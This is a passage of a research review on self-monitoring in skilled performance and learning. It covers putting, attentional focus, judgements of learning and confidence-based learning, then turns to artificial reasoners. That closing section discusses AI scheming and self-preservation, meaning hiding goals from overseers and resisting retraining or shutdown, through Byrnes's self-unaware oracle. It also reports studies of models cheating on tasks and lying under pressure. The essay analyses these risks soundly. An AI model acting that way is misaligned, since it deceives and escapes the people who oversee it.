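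In another experiment, experienced golfers and beginners used either a normal putter or one with an S-shaped, oddly weighted shaft. The experienced golfers putted less accurately with the odd putter and remembered more about what they had done. Beginners' accuracy and memories were about the same with either putter. The odd putter apparently forced the experienced golfers to attend to movements they usually made without thinking.

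Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson argue in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that the memory test invited people to explain the putt rather than report what they were thinking, because it asked them to describe it so that a friend could copy it. They had 52 golfers think aloud while putting from changing positions. The better players voiced about six relevant thoughts per putt and the weaker players about four. Part of the difference came from thoughts about strategy, such as judging the distance or choosing a line, which averaged 1.5 per putt for the better players and 0.7 for the weaker players. Thoughts about the mechanics of the stroke averaged less than one per putt in both groups.

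Arsal and colleagues conclude that experts control their putting consciously. Their results show that experts think when they putt, but they are weaker evidence of conscious control over the stroke itself, because the better players thought about the stroke no more than the weaker ones did. An expert could plan the line carefully and leave the stroke to habit, and would then have little to report about the stroke.

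### Getting used to being watched

Poor memory for a movement does not show that attending to it does harm. Beilock and Carr tested whether it does by training beginners to putt in three ways. Eighteen people simply practised, 18 practised while listening for a target word, and 18 practised in front of a video camera, having heard that golf teachers would study the film. Each took 270 putts, followed by 18 ordinary putts and 18 under pressure. For the last set, they could win $5 by improving their accuracy by 20%. They also heard that a partner had already managed this and would lose the money if they failed.

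The people who had simply practised putted significantly worse under pressure, as did those who had practised with the distraction. Those who had practised on camera did slightly better, but not significantly so (P < 0.09). In a further experiment, Beilock and Carr applied pressure after only 27 practice putts, and it seemed to help both the filmed and the distracted groups. After 225 more training putts, pressure helped the filmed group but harmed the distracted group.

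This fits the explicit monitoring theory, since beginners still need to think about each step. But the pressured putts always came after the unpressured ones, so ordinary learning may account for some of the early improvement. The camera may also have gotten people used to feeling anxious, without making them study their movements. The participants were students who had taken a few hundred putts, so the experiments are weaker evidence about professionals.

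Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) had experienced golfers putt while listening for a tone, or while monitoring their swing and saying "stop" when the club finished moving. They putted worse when they monitored the swing. Footballers dribbled through a row of markers while listening for a word or keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Tracking the foot made skilled players dribble worse with their right foot but better with their weaker left foot. It helped beginners with either foot. Whether attending to a movement helps or harms a person can therefore depend on how well they have learned that movement.

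### Skills learned with few rules

Someone who never learned any rules for putting would have none to think about when anxious. In 1992, Masters taught one group to putt with instructions, while another group practised without them and did a speaking task that kept them from working out rules. Under stress, the group with instructions stopped improving, but the other group kept improving.

The comparison was flawed because the second group no longer had to do the speaking task during the stress test, which made putting easier. Mullen, Hardy and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, added a group that kept up the speaking task throughout. They expected this group to suffer as the instructed group did, which would have contradicted Masters, but it kept improving. The result is encouraging but not firm, because the experiment had only 32 people in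 four groups.

Later research has given the idea modest support. Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, reviewed 25 trials of methods that limit how many rules people learn, such as teaching by analogy (for example, telling basketball players to shoot as if putting cookies into a jar on a high shelf). If these methods make a skill more automatic, people should be better able to do something else while performing it. Most of the 39 comparisons showed no difference, while nine favoured learning with few rules and two favoured explicit teaching. Kal and colleagues could not tell how biased the trials were, and doing two things at once is only an indirect test of performing under pressure.

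Masters also thought that some people are more inclined than others to take conscious control of their movements, a tendency he called reinvestment. *Conscious monitoring and control (reinvestment) in surgical performance under pressure* reports that trainee surgeons with a strong tendency to reinvest sped up less than others when short of time. *The effects of internal representations on performance and fluidity* reports no such link in a precision task done without pressure. These findings are correlational, and the surgeons who sped up less may have sensibly chosen not to hurry.

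### Attending to the body or to its effects

Much more research has compared two kinds of instruction. One asks people to focus internally, on their own bodies, for example on the movement of the arm during a badminton serve. The other asks them to focus externally, on the effect of the movement, such as the path of the racket. Gabriele Wulf, who began this research in 1998, and her colleagues proposed that an internal focus interferes with automatic processes by making people control their movements consciously.

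*Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021), the largest review, combined 73 studies of immediate performance (1,824 participants) and 40 studies of learning (1,274 participants). An external focus was better on every measure, and its advantage did not depend significantly on age, health or level of skill. The finding on skill fits poorly with the theory that attention breaks up automatic routines, because beginners have no such routines and so should be harmed little by an internal focus.

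McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the same studies to allow for the possibility that researchers and journals had left out disappointing results. If focus made no difference and many small studies each compared two groups of 20 people, about one study in 40 would still find a statistically significant advantage for an external focus by chance, with an advantage of at least 0.64 standard deviations. If journals published mainly those studies, a review would find a large effect that did not exist.

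Chua and colleagues had considered publication bias. They averaged only the results that did not significantly favour an external focus, still found an advantage for it, and concluded that no amount of bias could explain it away. McKay and colleagues point out that this method works only if all such results were equally likely to go unpublished. If journals accepted results that narrowly missed significance more readily than results favouring an internal focus, the average would still be too high.

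They therefore fitted 36 statistical models, most of which assumed some form of reporting bias, and gave more weight to those that matched the data better. The table compares the two analyses. Effects are in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour an external focus, except in the last row, where they favour attending to a more distant effect over a nearer one.

| Measure | Chua and colleagues | McKay and colleagues | Bayes factor for no effect |
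|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 | 5.75 |
| Later test of the same skill | 0.58 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Test on a changed task | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Efficiency of muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| Distant or near effect | 0.22 | −0.01 | 3.8 |

The Bayes factor of 5.75 means that the results were 5.75 times as probable if focus has no average effect on performance as if it has one. If the two hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of no effect is now 5.75 / 6.75, or 85%. For the later test of the same skill, a Bayes factor of 1.3 raises that chance only from 50% to 57%, which is hardly any evidence.

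The Bayes factor also depends on which effect sizes the hypothesis of an effect allows. McKay and colleagues allowed almost any size, including very large ones. Results from a tiny real effect would look much like results from no effect, so they could count as evidence for no effect.

McKay and colleagues' 95% credible interval for immediate performance runs from 0 to 0.17, which excludes the earlier estimate of 0.26. For the later test it runs from −0.17 to 0.74, which includes both no effect and the full advantage that Chua and colleagues reported. McKay and colleagues say that they may have overcorrected and that they do not know whether an external focus has meaningful benefits. They had found similar bias in research on letting learners control their own practice.

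The studies' results also differ by more than chance would produce. Individual effects on performance vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.40. If they follow a bell curve, an external focus would help by more than 0.2 standard deviations in roughly three situations in ten, and an internal focus would do so in about as many. Nobody knows which situations these are, and some of the variation may come from differences in how researchers ran the studies.

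A newer review, *The effectiveness of different attentional foci* (Favre-Bulle et al., 2024), does not settle the matter. It combined 12 trials of sports skills and again favoured an external focus over an internal one. The largest effects came from a "holistic" focus on the general feeling of the movement, but only one study tested it.

### Putting a skill or a thought into words

If describing something disrupted it, reporting on oneself would do harm. The best-known evidence of such disruption concerns memory for faces. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

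Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories as a registered replication, meaning that a journal approved the plan before anyone collected data. People who described the robber immediately after the film were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who did not describe him. The difference was 16 points when they described him 20 minutes later, just before the line-up. The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. Describing the robber may have made people more reluctant to choose anyone, like a patient with a strict criterion for saying "seen", rather than impairing their memory. These explanations can't be separated here because the robber was in every line-up.

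Putting reasoning into words does not seem to harm it. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons of people who did tasks while reporting their thoughts with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made people slower, but its average effect on accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. People who also had to explain what they were doing tended to do better. In Arsal and colleagues' experiment, thinking aloud lengthened the time per putt from about 18 seconds to 22 but did not significantly change how many putts went in.

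Thinking aloud asks people to voice thoughts they are already having, whereas Beilock and Carr's golfers had to attend to a part of the swing that they would normally have ignored. This difference may explain why attending to the swing harmed performance while thinking aloud does not.

### Experts who monitor themselves on purpose

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the idea that experts perform best when they do not think. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing, and that this helps them do it well. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016), as described by Arsal and colleagues, propose that experts leave the stable parts of a task largely to habit and use conscious control for the parts that change. A driver, for example, can brake largely by habit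 because braking works in much the same way every time, but she has to keep watching the traffic and planning. On this view, experts need conscious control most in difficult or unfamiliar conditions, and they notice through monitoring when their habits are no longer enough.

Skilled performers can sometimes attend to what they are doing without performing worse. Arsal and colleagues' better players had more thoughts on longer putts and when they moved to a new position. Skilled footballers dribbled better with the weaker foot when they watched it. Toner and Moran (2011), whose work Arsal and colleagues also describe, asked expert golfers to correct a flaw in their technique, and doing so consciously did not make them putt worse. These golfers chose what to attend to, whereas in the experiments that found harm, the researcher usually chose, and may have chosen something the performer had no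 use for monitoring, such as the end of a golf swing.

The evidence for Christensen and his colleagues' view is still thin. Golfers had more thoughts on hard putts, and a group putted no worse after a correction, but neither finding shows that the thoughts or the correction improved their putting. None of these studies compared experts who monitored themselves in a real crisis with equally good experts who did not.

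The claim that self-knowledge harms skilled performance holds up only as a claim about attention. Making people watch one part of a movement they have mastered can make them perform it worse, at least in small experiments on simple tasks such as putting and dribbling. Having the knowledge seems to matter much less, since the golf team could describe a typical putt in more detail than anyone else and still putted best. The main evidence that knowing the rules does harm comes from Masters's line of research, where the experiments are small and the later trials mostly found no difference. Judging the result doesn't cause the same harm, because a golfer can notice that she keeps missing to the left, and practise accordingly, without thinking about her wrists during the next putt.

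## How self-monitoring guides learning

Self-monitoring may matter little while people use a skill and much more while they learn it, because learners have to decide what to practise and for how long.

Monitoring helps performance when people are free to withhold answers. In a 1996 experiment by Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, people who had to answer every question got 28% of general knowledge questions right. When they could leave questions blank, 75% of the answers they gave were right. On deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney, accuracy rose only from 12% to 21%. Dunlosky and Thiede (2013), who describe the experiment in a handbook chapter, explain that people could not withhold wrong answers they felt sure of. Learners face a similar problem when they use their judgements to choose what to study.

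### Judging, choosing and stopping

A student learning vocabulary has to judge how well she knows the words, choose which ones to study, test herself, revise her judgements and decide when to stop. Psychologists use the term "judgement of learning" for her estimate of how likely she is to remember a word later. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words such as "dog–spoon", rate how likely they are to recall "spoon" when they see "dog", and then choose which pairs to study again.

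People generally spend more time on the word pairs they rate as poorly learned, but a pair's difficulty could affect both the rating and the study time. To test whether people's judgements guide their choices, Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn (2008) showed them some pairs once in a first round and three times in a second, and other pairs three times and then once. People remembered both sets equally well by the end, but they gave higher ratings to the pairs they had seen three times in the first round and more often chose to restudy the others. They chose what to study based on their mistaken judgements rather than on how well they knew the pairs.

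Learners do not always concentrate on what they know least. People who had to learn only six of 30 pairs, or who had only 15 seconds for all 30, sensibly spent most of their time on the easiest ones. Other choices come from habit. *Self-Regulated Learning* (Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell, 2013) reports that English speakers tend to study a list from left to right or top to bottom, whatever the difficulty of the items.

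People also tend to drop an item as soon as they think they have learned it, although recalling it again would strengthen their memory. In a survey of 472 students in Los Angeles, around 90% said they tested themselves. About 70% did so to find out how well they knew the material, and only 18% because they learned more that way than by rereading. Students who test themselves only to check what they know have no reason to recall an item again after they get it right.

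### Why people misjudge their learning

People infer how well they have learned something from clues, so a judgement of learning can be only as good as the clues behind it. If a judgement depends on a single clue and has no other connection with later recall, then

correlation of judgement with recall = correlation of judgement with clue × correlation of clue with recall.

When a learner's ratings of her future recall correlate at 0.8 with how quickly answers come to mind, their accuracy depends on how speed relates to recall. If speed correlates with recall at 0.5, her ratings will correlate with recall at 0.4. If speed correlates with recall at −0.3, her ratings will correlate with recall at −0.24, so she will tend to give higher ratings to answers she is less likely to recall.

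In a 1998 study by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz, people answered trivia questions and predicted whether they would later be able to write down each answer on a blank sheet, without seeing the questions again. They thought they were more likely to remember answers that had come to mind quickly, but they were actually more likely to remember those that had taken longer to find. Quick recall is usually a good sign that someone will remember an answer, and people who judge by speed predict their scores fairly well when the later test repeats the questions.

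Ease of reading misleads people in the same way. In an experiment that Bjork and colleagues describe, the size of the type affected how much people predicted they would remember. The number of further chances to study hardly affected their predictions, although it had a large effect on what they remembered. People made these predictions when they could see the type but had not yet felt the benefit of further study.

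Koriat and Bjork (2005) argue that when learners predict what they will know during a test, they fail to discount the information they can see while studying. They cite an earlier study in which people judged how hard an anagram would be for others. People who had first solved it themselves judged fairly well, but those who had the solution in front of them did much worse. A student who rereads a chapter and finds it obvious is also judging with the answers in view.

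People fail to account for forgetting when they predict how much they will remember on a test. In a 2004 study, participants' predictions were the same whether the test would follow immediately, in a week or in a year, even though they knew that people forget. They allowed for forgetting once the researchers drew attention to it. Learners can be overconfident about what they know now and also underestimate how much more they would learn by studying further. Both errors can lead them to stop studying too early.

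Choosing a study method is harder still, because less effective methods often feel better. In a series of experiments, 90% of students remembered more after spacing out their study of each item than after massing it, though when the study sessions were over, 72% said that massing had worked better. Massed study does make an item easier to recall a few moments after studying it, so these students were probably right about how well they were doing at the time but wrong about what they would remember later.

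People can predict their recall more accurately if they wait before judging what they have learned. When they judge a word pair some time after studying it, and see only the first word, the rank correlation between their judgements and their later recall rises above 0.9. It stays below 0.6 when they judge immediately or with both words in view. After a delay, people have to try to retrieve the answer, as they will on the test. Part of the gain may not reflect better self-monitoring, because retrieving a word also strengthens the memory of it, which helps to make the prediction come true. Bjork and colleagues regard this question as open.

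### Does better monitoring improve learning?

In 1992, Begg, Martin and Needham concluded that monitoring one's memory does not contribute usefully to it. They had found that people who monitored their learning less accurately could even score higher. But they had fixed the study time for every item, so nobody could use an accurate judgement.

In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), 66 students read six encyclopedia articles, each more than 1,100 words long, on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, a second wrote them right after reading each text, and a third wrote none. Everyone then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test. They were told only their total score, chose which texts to reread, and took a longer test.

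The students who wrote keywords after a delay had a much better idea of which texts they had understood. Thiede and colleagues suggest that immediately after reading, people can find keywords even for a text they barely followed, because its words are still in mind. Later they can do so only for texts they have understood.

These students also chose better which texts to reread. The rank correlation between their ratings and their decisions to reread was −0.79, compared with −0.35 and −0.36 in the other groups, so they were much more likely to reread texts they thought they had not understood. All three groups reread a similar number of texts, between two and three. The table gives the percentage of questions students answered correctly.

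| When students wrote keywords | Reread texts, first test | Reread texts, second test | Other texts, first test | Other texts, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all six texts | 27% | 71% | 78% | 67% |
| After each text | 43% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| Never | 44% | 57% | 55% | 60% |

The first group chose texts on which they had scored about as well as they would have by guessing among four options. Writing keywords had not significantly raised scores on the first test, but on the second test the first group answered 69% of the repeated questions correctly, compared with 53% and 56% for the other two groups. The results for new questions were similar.

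Better choices of what to reread can't be the whole explanation, because if rereading brought any text up to the same level, the three groups would have scored about the same on the texts they reread. The first group did much better, perhaps because they also had a clearer idea of what they had missed within each text. The experiment was also small, and the difference in improvement between the groups was only just statistically significant.

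In *The importance of monitoring and self-regulation during multitrial learning*, Thiede found that people who monitored their learning more accurately, and regulated their study more effectively, scored higher in a task with several rounds of study. In 2012, John Dunlosky and Katherine Rawson found that overconfident students learning key terms from introductory psychology textbooks stopped studying too early and remembered less. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that links accurate monitoring with better grades, but this link could also arise because people who know a subject well find it easier to judge their knowledge of it.

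### Confidence as a substitute for feedback

Many learners cannot check their answers the way a student can check her vocabulary against a dictionary, so their own confidence may take the place of feedback.

Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, had 29 people judge which way faint stripes tilted and rate their confidence, without ever telling them whether they were right. During training, the contrast they needed to be right about 80% of the time fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. They improved only for stripes near the direction they had practised, vertical or horizontal, and the improvement was still detectable ten weeks later.

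The researchers explained this with a model in which detectors for each tilt feed two decision units, one for each answer. After every trial, the model compares the person's confidence with a running average of their recent confidence:

change in a connection = learning rate × (confidence − expected confidence) × detector activity × decision activity.

Suppose someone's expected confidence is 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and she rates her confidence on a trial at 0.80. The difference is 0.30, so the active connections become stronger, and the most active ones change the most. Her expected confidence also rises by 0.16 to 0.66, at the study's typical rate of 0.53. If she then rates the next trial at 0.40, the difference is −0.26, and the connections active on that trial become weaker.

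As people practised, the model's connections between detectors and the matching answers grew stronger, and those to the opposite answers grew weaker. People with larger changes also improved more, with correlations of about 0.45. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, followed the difference between actual and expected confidence, and the strength of this response predicted how much each person learned. These are correlations in a small group, so they do not prove that confidence caused the learning. The model also implies that someone who felt sure of her wrong answers would train herself to repeat them.

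If confidence acts as feedback, people with more accurate confidence should learn more. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* (Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle, 2018) gives the example of a radiologist who wants to find out whether exposure to a chemical raises the risk of cancer, but rarely learns whether a tumour she suspected was real. In the experiment, 65 people judged which of two circles contained more dots, and a shape appeared before each of the 600 trials. One shape meant that the left circle would have more dots 75% of the time, another meant the same for the right circle, and the third meant nothing. People had to work out what each shape meant without feedback.

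Confidence helps here because people can use it to choose which of their own answers to learn from. Suppose the "left" shape appears on 200 trials, "left" is the correct answer on 75% of them, and a person judges the dots correctly 70% of the time without being influenced by the shape. She will answer "left" on 60% of those trials (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30), which is 2.8 standard errors above the 50% she would expect after a meaningless shape. Now suppose she is sure of half her answers, and 85% of these are right, compared with 55% of the rest. If she counts only the answers she is sure of, 67.5% will be "left", which is 3.5 standard errors above 50%, although she is using only half the trials.

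In a separate session, people rated their confidence in 512 such judgements. The 35 people who identified all three shapes had an average M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency, of 0.97, while the 30 who did not averaged 0.76. The difference was only modestly significant (P = 0.042), but it remained when the researchers adjusted for memory, motivation and accuracy at the start of the learning session. Those who identified the shapes also used them, choosing correctly on 80% of trials when the shape pointed to the correct circle and 66% when it pointed to the wrong one, while the others scored 70% either way. However, metacognitive efficiency did not correlate with overall accuracy in the learning session, and predicted it only after similar adjustments.

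### Learning without monitoring

Much learning seems to need neither outside feedback nor self-monitoring. People catching a ball, for example, learn to use an angle they cannot describe. According to *The value of confidence*, exposure to a stimulus alone often improves people's perception of it, and a sense of accomplishment in an unrelated task can improve it even when people are unaware of the stimulus. Researchers understand the role of confidence in learning less well than the role of outside feedback, according to *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*.

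Research on self-controlled practice seemed to show that learners benefit from managing their own training. In these experiments, one group chooses some part of its practice, often when to receive feedback, and another group has no choice. Self-monitoring could explain a benefit, because a learner who can tell a good throw from a bad one might ask for feedback when she needs it most. Having a choice could also help by motivating people.

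The benefit of self-controlled practice is now in doubt. In published experiments, it improved learning by 0.54 standard deviations on average. In *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023) corrected for missing results, and the estimate fell to 0.03, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.25. The Bayes factor was 3.16 in favour of no effect, which would raise the probability of no effect from 50% to 76%.

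An average study in this field had an estimated 6% chance of finding a statistically significant result, compared with 5% for a study of something that has no effect. Yet 48% of the published experiments reported significant results, which is very hard to explain unless many nonsignificant results went unpublished. Four larger preregistered experiments found no benefit from giving learners a choice. In one, 100 people chose when to get feedback while learning to toss bean bags with their weaker arm, and they learned no more than 100 people who had no choice.

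McKay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many results are missing, and that a very small benefit remains possible. Their main estimate leaves out two experiments with extreme results. With those included, the evidence still favoured no average effect, but the effects varied much more between experiments.

This research weakens the case for letting learners control their practice more than the case for accurate monitoring. The experiments were not designed to improve people's monitoring, and people with poor judgement may gain nothing from making their own choices. Someone who practises a single throw also has fewer choices than a student with six texts, only some of which she understands. Thiede and colleagues' students gained from choosing only when they could tell which texts they understood.

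### Teaching people to monitor themselves

Experience corrects some mistaken beliefs about learning. At first, people expect to remember word pairs equally well whether they repeat them or imagine the two things together, although imagining works much better. Dunlosky and Thiede report that after people study with both methods and take a test, they expect to do better with imagery. The students who preferred massed study had also tried the alternative, but their feeling that massed study was going well seems to have outweighed their results. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* deals with illusions that persist despite feedback on both what people remembered and how accurate their judgements were.

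Recent trials of self-controlled feedback have measured metacognition directly, with mixed results. *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning*, from 2026, reports that gymnasts benefited from choosing when to receive feedback on their movements, and attributes this to motivation and metacognition. This one positive trial changes little, because many earlier benefits shrank. *Effect of Self-Controlled Feedback on Motor Learning*, also from 2026, found that learners who controlled their feedback scored no higher on a metacognition questionnaire than those who did not. It had only 14 people in each group and gave the questionnaire only after practice, so it could not have detected a change.

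Teaching aimed at how people think has given more encouraging results in at least one task. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, people planned a route three steps ahead, and researchers scored them from 0 (choosing at random) to 100 (the best possible play). Those who practised without feedback averaged 77. An automated tutor that commented on how people planned improved their scores more than one that told them which way to go after they had chosen. People learned a particular way of planning in a simple game, which is much narrower than learning to judge themselves in general.

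### An error signal and a picture of oneself

Besides its connections, Guggenmos and colleagues' model keeps only a single number that describes the learner's recent confidence. It does not represent what she is good at, how she learns or how soon she will forget. Animals may be able to use uncertainty in the same limited way. Fleming and Dolan note that dolphins, pigeons and monkeys earn more rewards by opting out of difficult choices, which need not involve any belief about themselves.

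To correct a mistake, a learner needs some sign that something went wrong. The sign can come from a teacher, the results of her action, or her own doubt, and it only has to concern the attempt she has just made.

Planning what to learn requires more than judging what one knows now. A student preparing for an exam in a month needs to know which chapters she has understood, which she can find out by trying to recall them. She also needs to know how much of each chapter she will have forgotten by the exam and which way of studying works best for her. Her sense of how well she knows the material now is a poor guide to both, and can mislead her even when it accurately reflects how easily she recalls the material today.

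The benefits of spacing and self-testing are general facts about memory, so a student can learn them from a book or follow a teacher's timetable without having to discover them by examining herself. Her view of her own learning may then be quite wrong without doing any harm, unless she abandons the timetable because it doesn't seem to be working.

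## What the human cases imply for artificial reasoners

A student with a wrong view of her own learning can still do well if she keeps to a good timetable. Some AI safety researchers have hoped for a program that goes further and reasons well with no view of itself at all. They worry about scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people who could retrain it or switch it off. To scheme, a system would seem to need some representation of itself, of the effects of its outputs and of what people might do to it, so a system without one might be unable to scheme on its own behalf, however capable it was.

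### An oracle with no "me"

The physicist Steven Byrnes described such a system in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). His oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, would build a model of the world by learning to predict hidden parts of huge collections of text and video. He calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or anything it causes. An oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico might learn from news stories that an AI project uses that computer, but its model would contain no "me" to connect with the project.

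To get a cure for cancer, people would have the oracle search its world model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. They would then test the treatment themselves. Once the oracle became famous, its predictions might include stories about itself, so Byrnes suggested asking for a cure found by people with no access to an AI oracle. He thought deception and self-preservation were impossible for a system that does not represent itself as a physical thing, though he described the proposal as brainstorming rather than rigorous argument.

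One reader accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but did not know how to build one. People often predict the world better when they know that they are part of it and affect it. Training for accurate prediction may therefore produce a self-model, and the reader saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. Byrnes partly agreed. He had given the example of an idealised computer that searches all possible prediction programs for the best one, and he admitted that the program it found might represent itself.

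Byrnes hoped that engineers could separate the variables that describe the world from those that describe the system's own workings, and verify that the two never mix. This is hard to do in a neural network, because training sets its internal values and nobody labels what they describe. Removing every trace of the system from its data looks no easier. Another reader had worked for a company that anonymised customer records to the legal standard, yet staff could still narrow a record down to about three people.

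Other readers doubted that removing the self-model would remove the danger. Evolution has no self, yet it has produced organisms that are very good at preserving themselves. If companies shut down the oracles whose answers displeased them, the surviving oracles might be those whose answers happened to keep them running, even though none had planned it. Byrnes thought this kind of selection would be much easier to control than deliberate planning. Another reply was that the danger comes from a system choosing its outputs for their predicted effects, rather than from self-awareness. A system that does not choose this way could store the sentence "I am running on this computer" without becoming any more dangerous.

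### From patients to programs

The human dissociations seem to offer Byrnes some support, since they show people performing well without knowing much about their own performance. The argument would go like this:

1. Some people do a task well without an accurate representation of how well they do it, or of how they do it.
2. So doing a task well does not require an accurate model of oneself doing it.
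3. Answering hard questions about the world is a task like any other.
4. So a program could answer such questions well while representing nothing about itself.
5. A program that represents nothing about itself cannot scheme for itself.

Blindsight, visual form agnosia and ordinary ball-catching support statements 1 and 2, at least for the tasks studied. The argument then takes two doubtful steps, from seeing and grasping to reasoning in general, and from an inaccurate self-model to no self-model.

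Some of the human cases involve a false self-model rather than a missing one. Many of the ball-catchers had a wrong theory of how they catch. Patients with anosognosia believe they have two working arms and act accordingly, sometimes losing independence as a result. An AI system with an equally false model of its abilities could still try to deceive people for its own sake, though it might do so badly. Byrnes's argument requires the self-model to be absent, and the absences in the human cases are very limited. GY, the blindsight patient, may lack an accurate record of the signals from his blind field, and HM had no memory of having practised his drawing task, but both men knew a great deal else about themselves.

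The patients' performance also depends on abilities they kept. GY understands the experimenter's question, remembers which key stands for which answer, and agrees to guess about things he says he cannot see. To do this, he uses faculties that represent him as a person taking part in an experiment. None of the patients performed well after losing every kind of self-representation, so we can't tell from these cases whether performance would survive that loss.

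The spared abilities are narrow. GY picks the interval in which a stimulus appeared, and DF opens her hand to the right width to grasp an object. None of the patients clearly made a plan using information they could not report. Finding a cure for cancer would require keeping many intermediate results, combining them and rechecking the doubtful ones. People do this kind of reasoning largely in steps they can describe. In the closest laboratory tasks, such as learning a hidden grammar, much of the apparent gap between skill and reportable knowledge closed when researchers looked more carefully at what people had learned.

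Most of the patients needed prompting, and nobody has clearly found a case of Block's imagined superblindsight, in which a patient prompts himself. The patients had also acquired their skills while they still had normal feedback. DF, for example, had 34 years of normal sight before her accident. People who catch balls also get feedback, because they find out each time whether they succeeded. Such cases are good evidence that a skill can operate without self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that a person could acquire a broad ability to reason without it.

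A defender of the argument can answer some of this by saying that needing a prompt is no defect in a tool. An oracle should wait for a question, and Byrnes wanted a system that never starts anything by itself. This reply does not apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and developers now build many of them.

A program could learn a great deal from feedback without a model of itself. When it predicts the next word of a text, for example, the correction comes from the text and concerns only that word. The model of perceptual learning that Guggenmos and colleagues proposed needs little more than an error signal and a running average of recent confidence.

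The defender may add that blindsight is narrow only because few routes from the eye survive the injury, and that engineers can build wider ones. Perhaps they can, but the argument would then depend on engineering rather than on evidence from the patients. It has a similar problem if the people who run the oracle do the work of GY's other faculties by choosing the questions and checking the answers. The program might then lack a self-model, but the people supplying its goals and judgement would have one.

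The patients therefore show that some kinds of self-knowledge can exist separately from some kinds of skill. Their cases are weak evidence about whether a general reasoner could do without the kind of self-knowledge that scheming requires, which is a representation of itself as something that acts on the world and that people can change.

### What language models can report about themselves

Language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini allow a more direct test, because they reason about a wide range of subjects and researchers can compare what they output about themselves with what they do. Byrnes named GPT-2, an early language model, as a possible ancestor of his oracle, but today's models are not oracles of his kind. After teaching them to predict text, developers train them with rewards, a method he wanted to avoid, and teach them to answer as an assistant that calls itself "I". They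 cannot show whether a self-unaware reasoner is possible, but they can show how accurate a capable reasoner's self-model is.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks, but the method worked only on simple tasks.

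In 2025, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues ran a study similar to the human one on choices between homes, which Adam Morris had also led. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights for each feature. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, though the training examples contained only choices. Further training in reporting made their reports more accurate, including those about other decisions.

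Later work has made it less clear where such accuracy comes from. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to one arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Yet both models, shown the two versions, predicted that their answer would stay the same. The researchers scored each model by how far it beat always giving the most common answer, because a model whose answers changed in 5% of cases could otherwise score 95% by always predicting no change. The models beat this baseline only slightly, and the most capable models did not always score best. Training improved the scores in three families of models, but Zeng and colleagues doubt that it gave the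 models privileged access to their own workings.

Privileged access would mean that a model describes itself better than it describes AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for this with nine sets of tests of behaviours such as giving in when a user wrongly objects, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model did these things in various situations, then correlated the rates with several kinds of prediction.

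| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate for itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", with the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, with the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

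The models described themselves no more accurately than they described AI assistants in general, and the leading models were no better in this respect than smaller ones. They did have distinctive traits to describe, since on some tests most of the variation was specific to each model. The comparison is less fair for long tasks, where the models saw only the opening situation.

Asking the models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did lower the rates of harmful behaviour they gave, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of Marcel and colleagues' stroke patients likewise overrated what they could do, but not what the examiner could do with the same condition. The causes may be quite different, because developers train models to behave well and to describe themselves as well behaved.

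These results are less reassuring about scheming than they look. A model may have most of the self-knowledge a schemer needs, even without knowing its own quirks, if it has a fairly good theory of how AI systems behave and how people treat them, and applies that theory to itself because it calls itself an AI assistant. Byrnes wanted his oracle's world model to leave out this connection between the oracle and AI systems in general.

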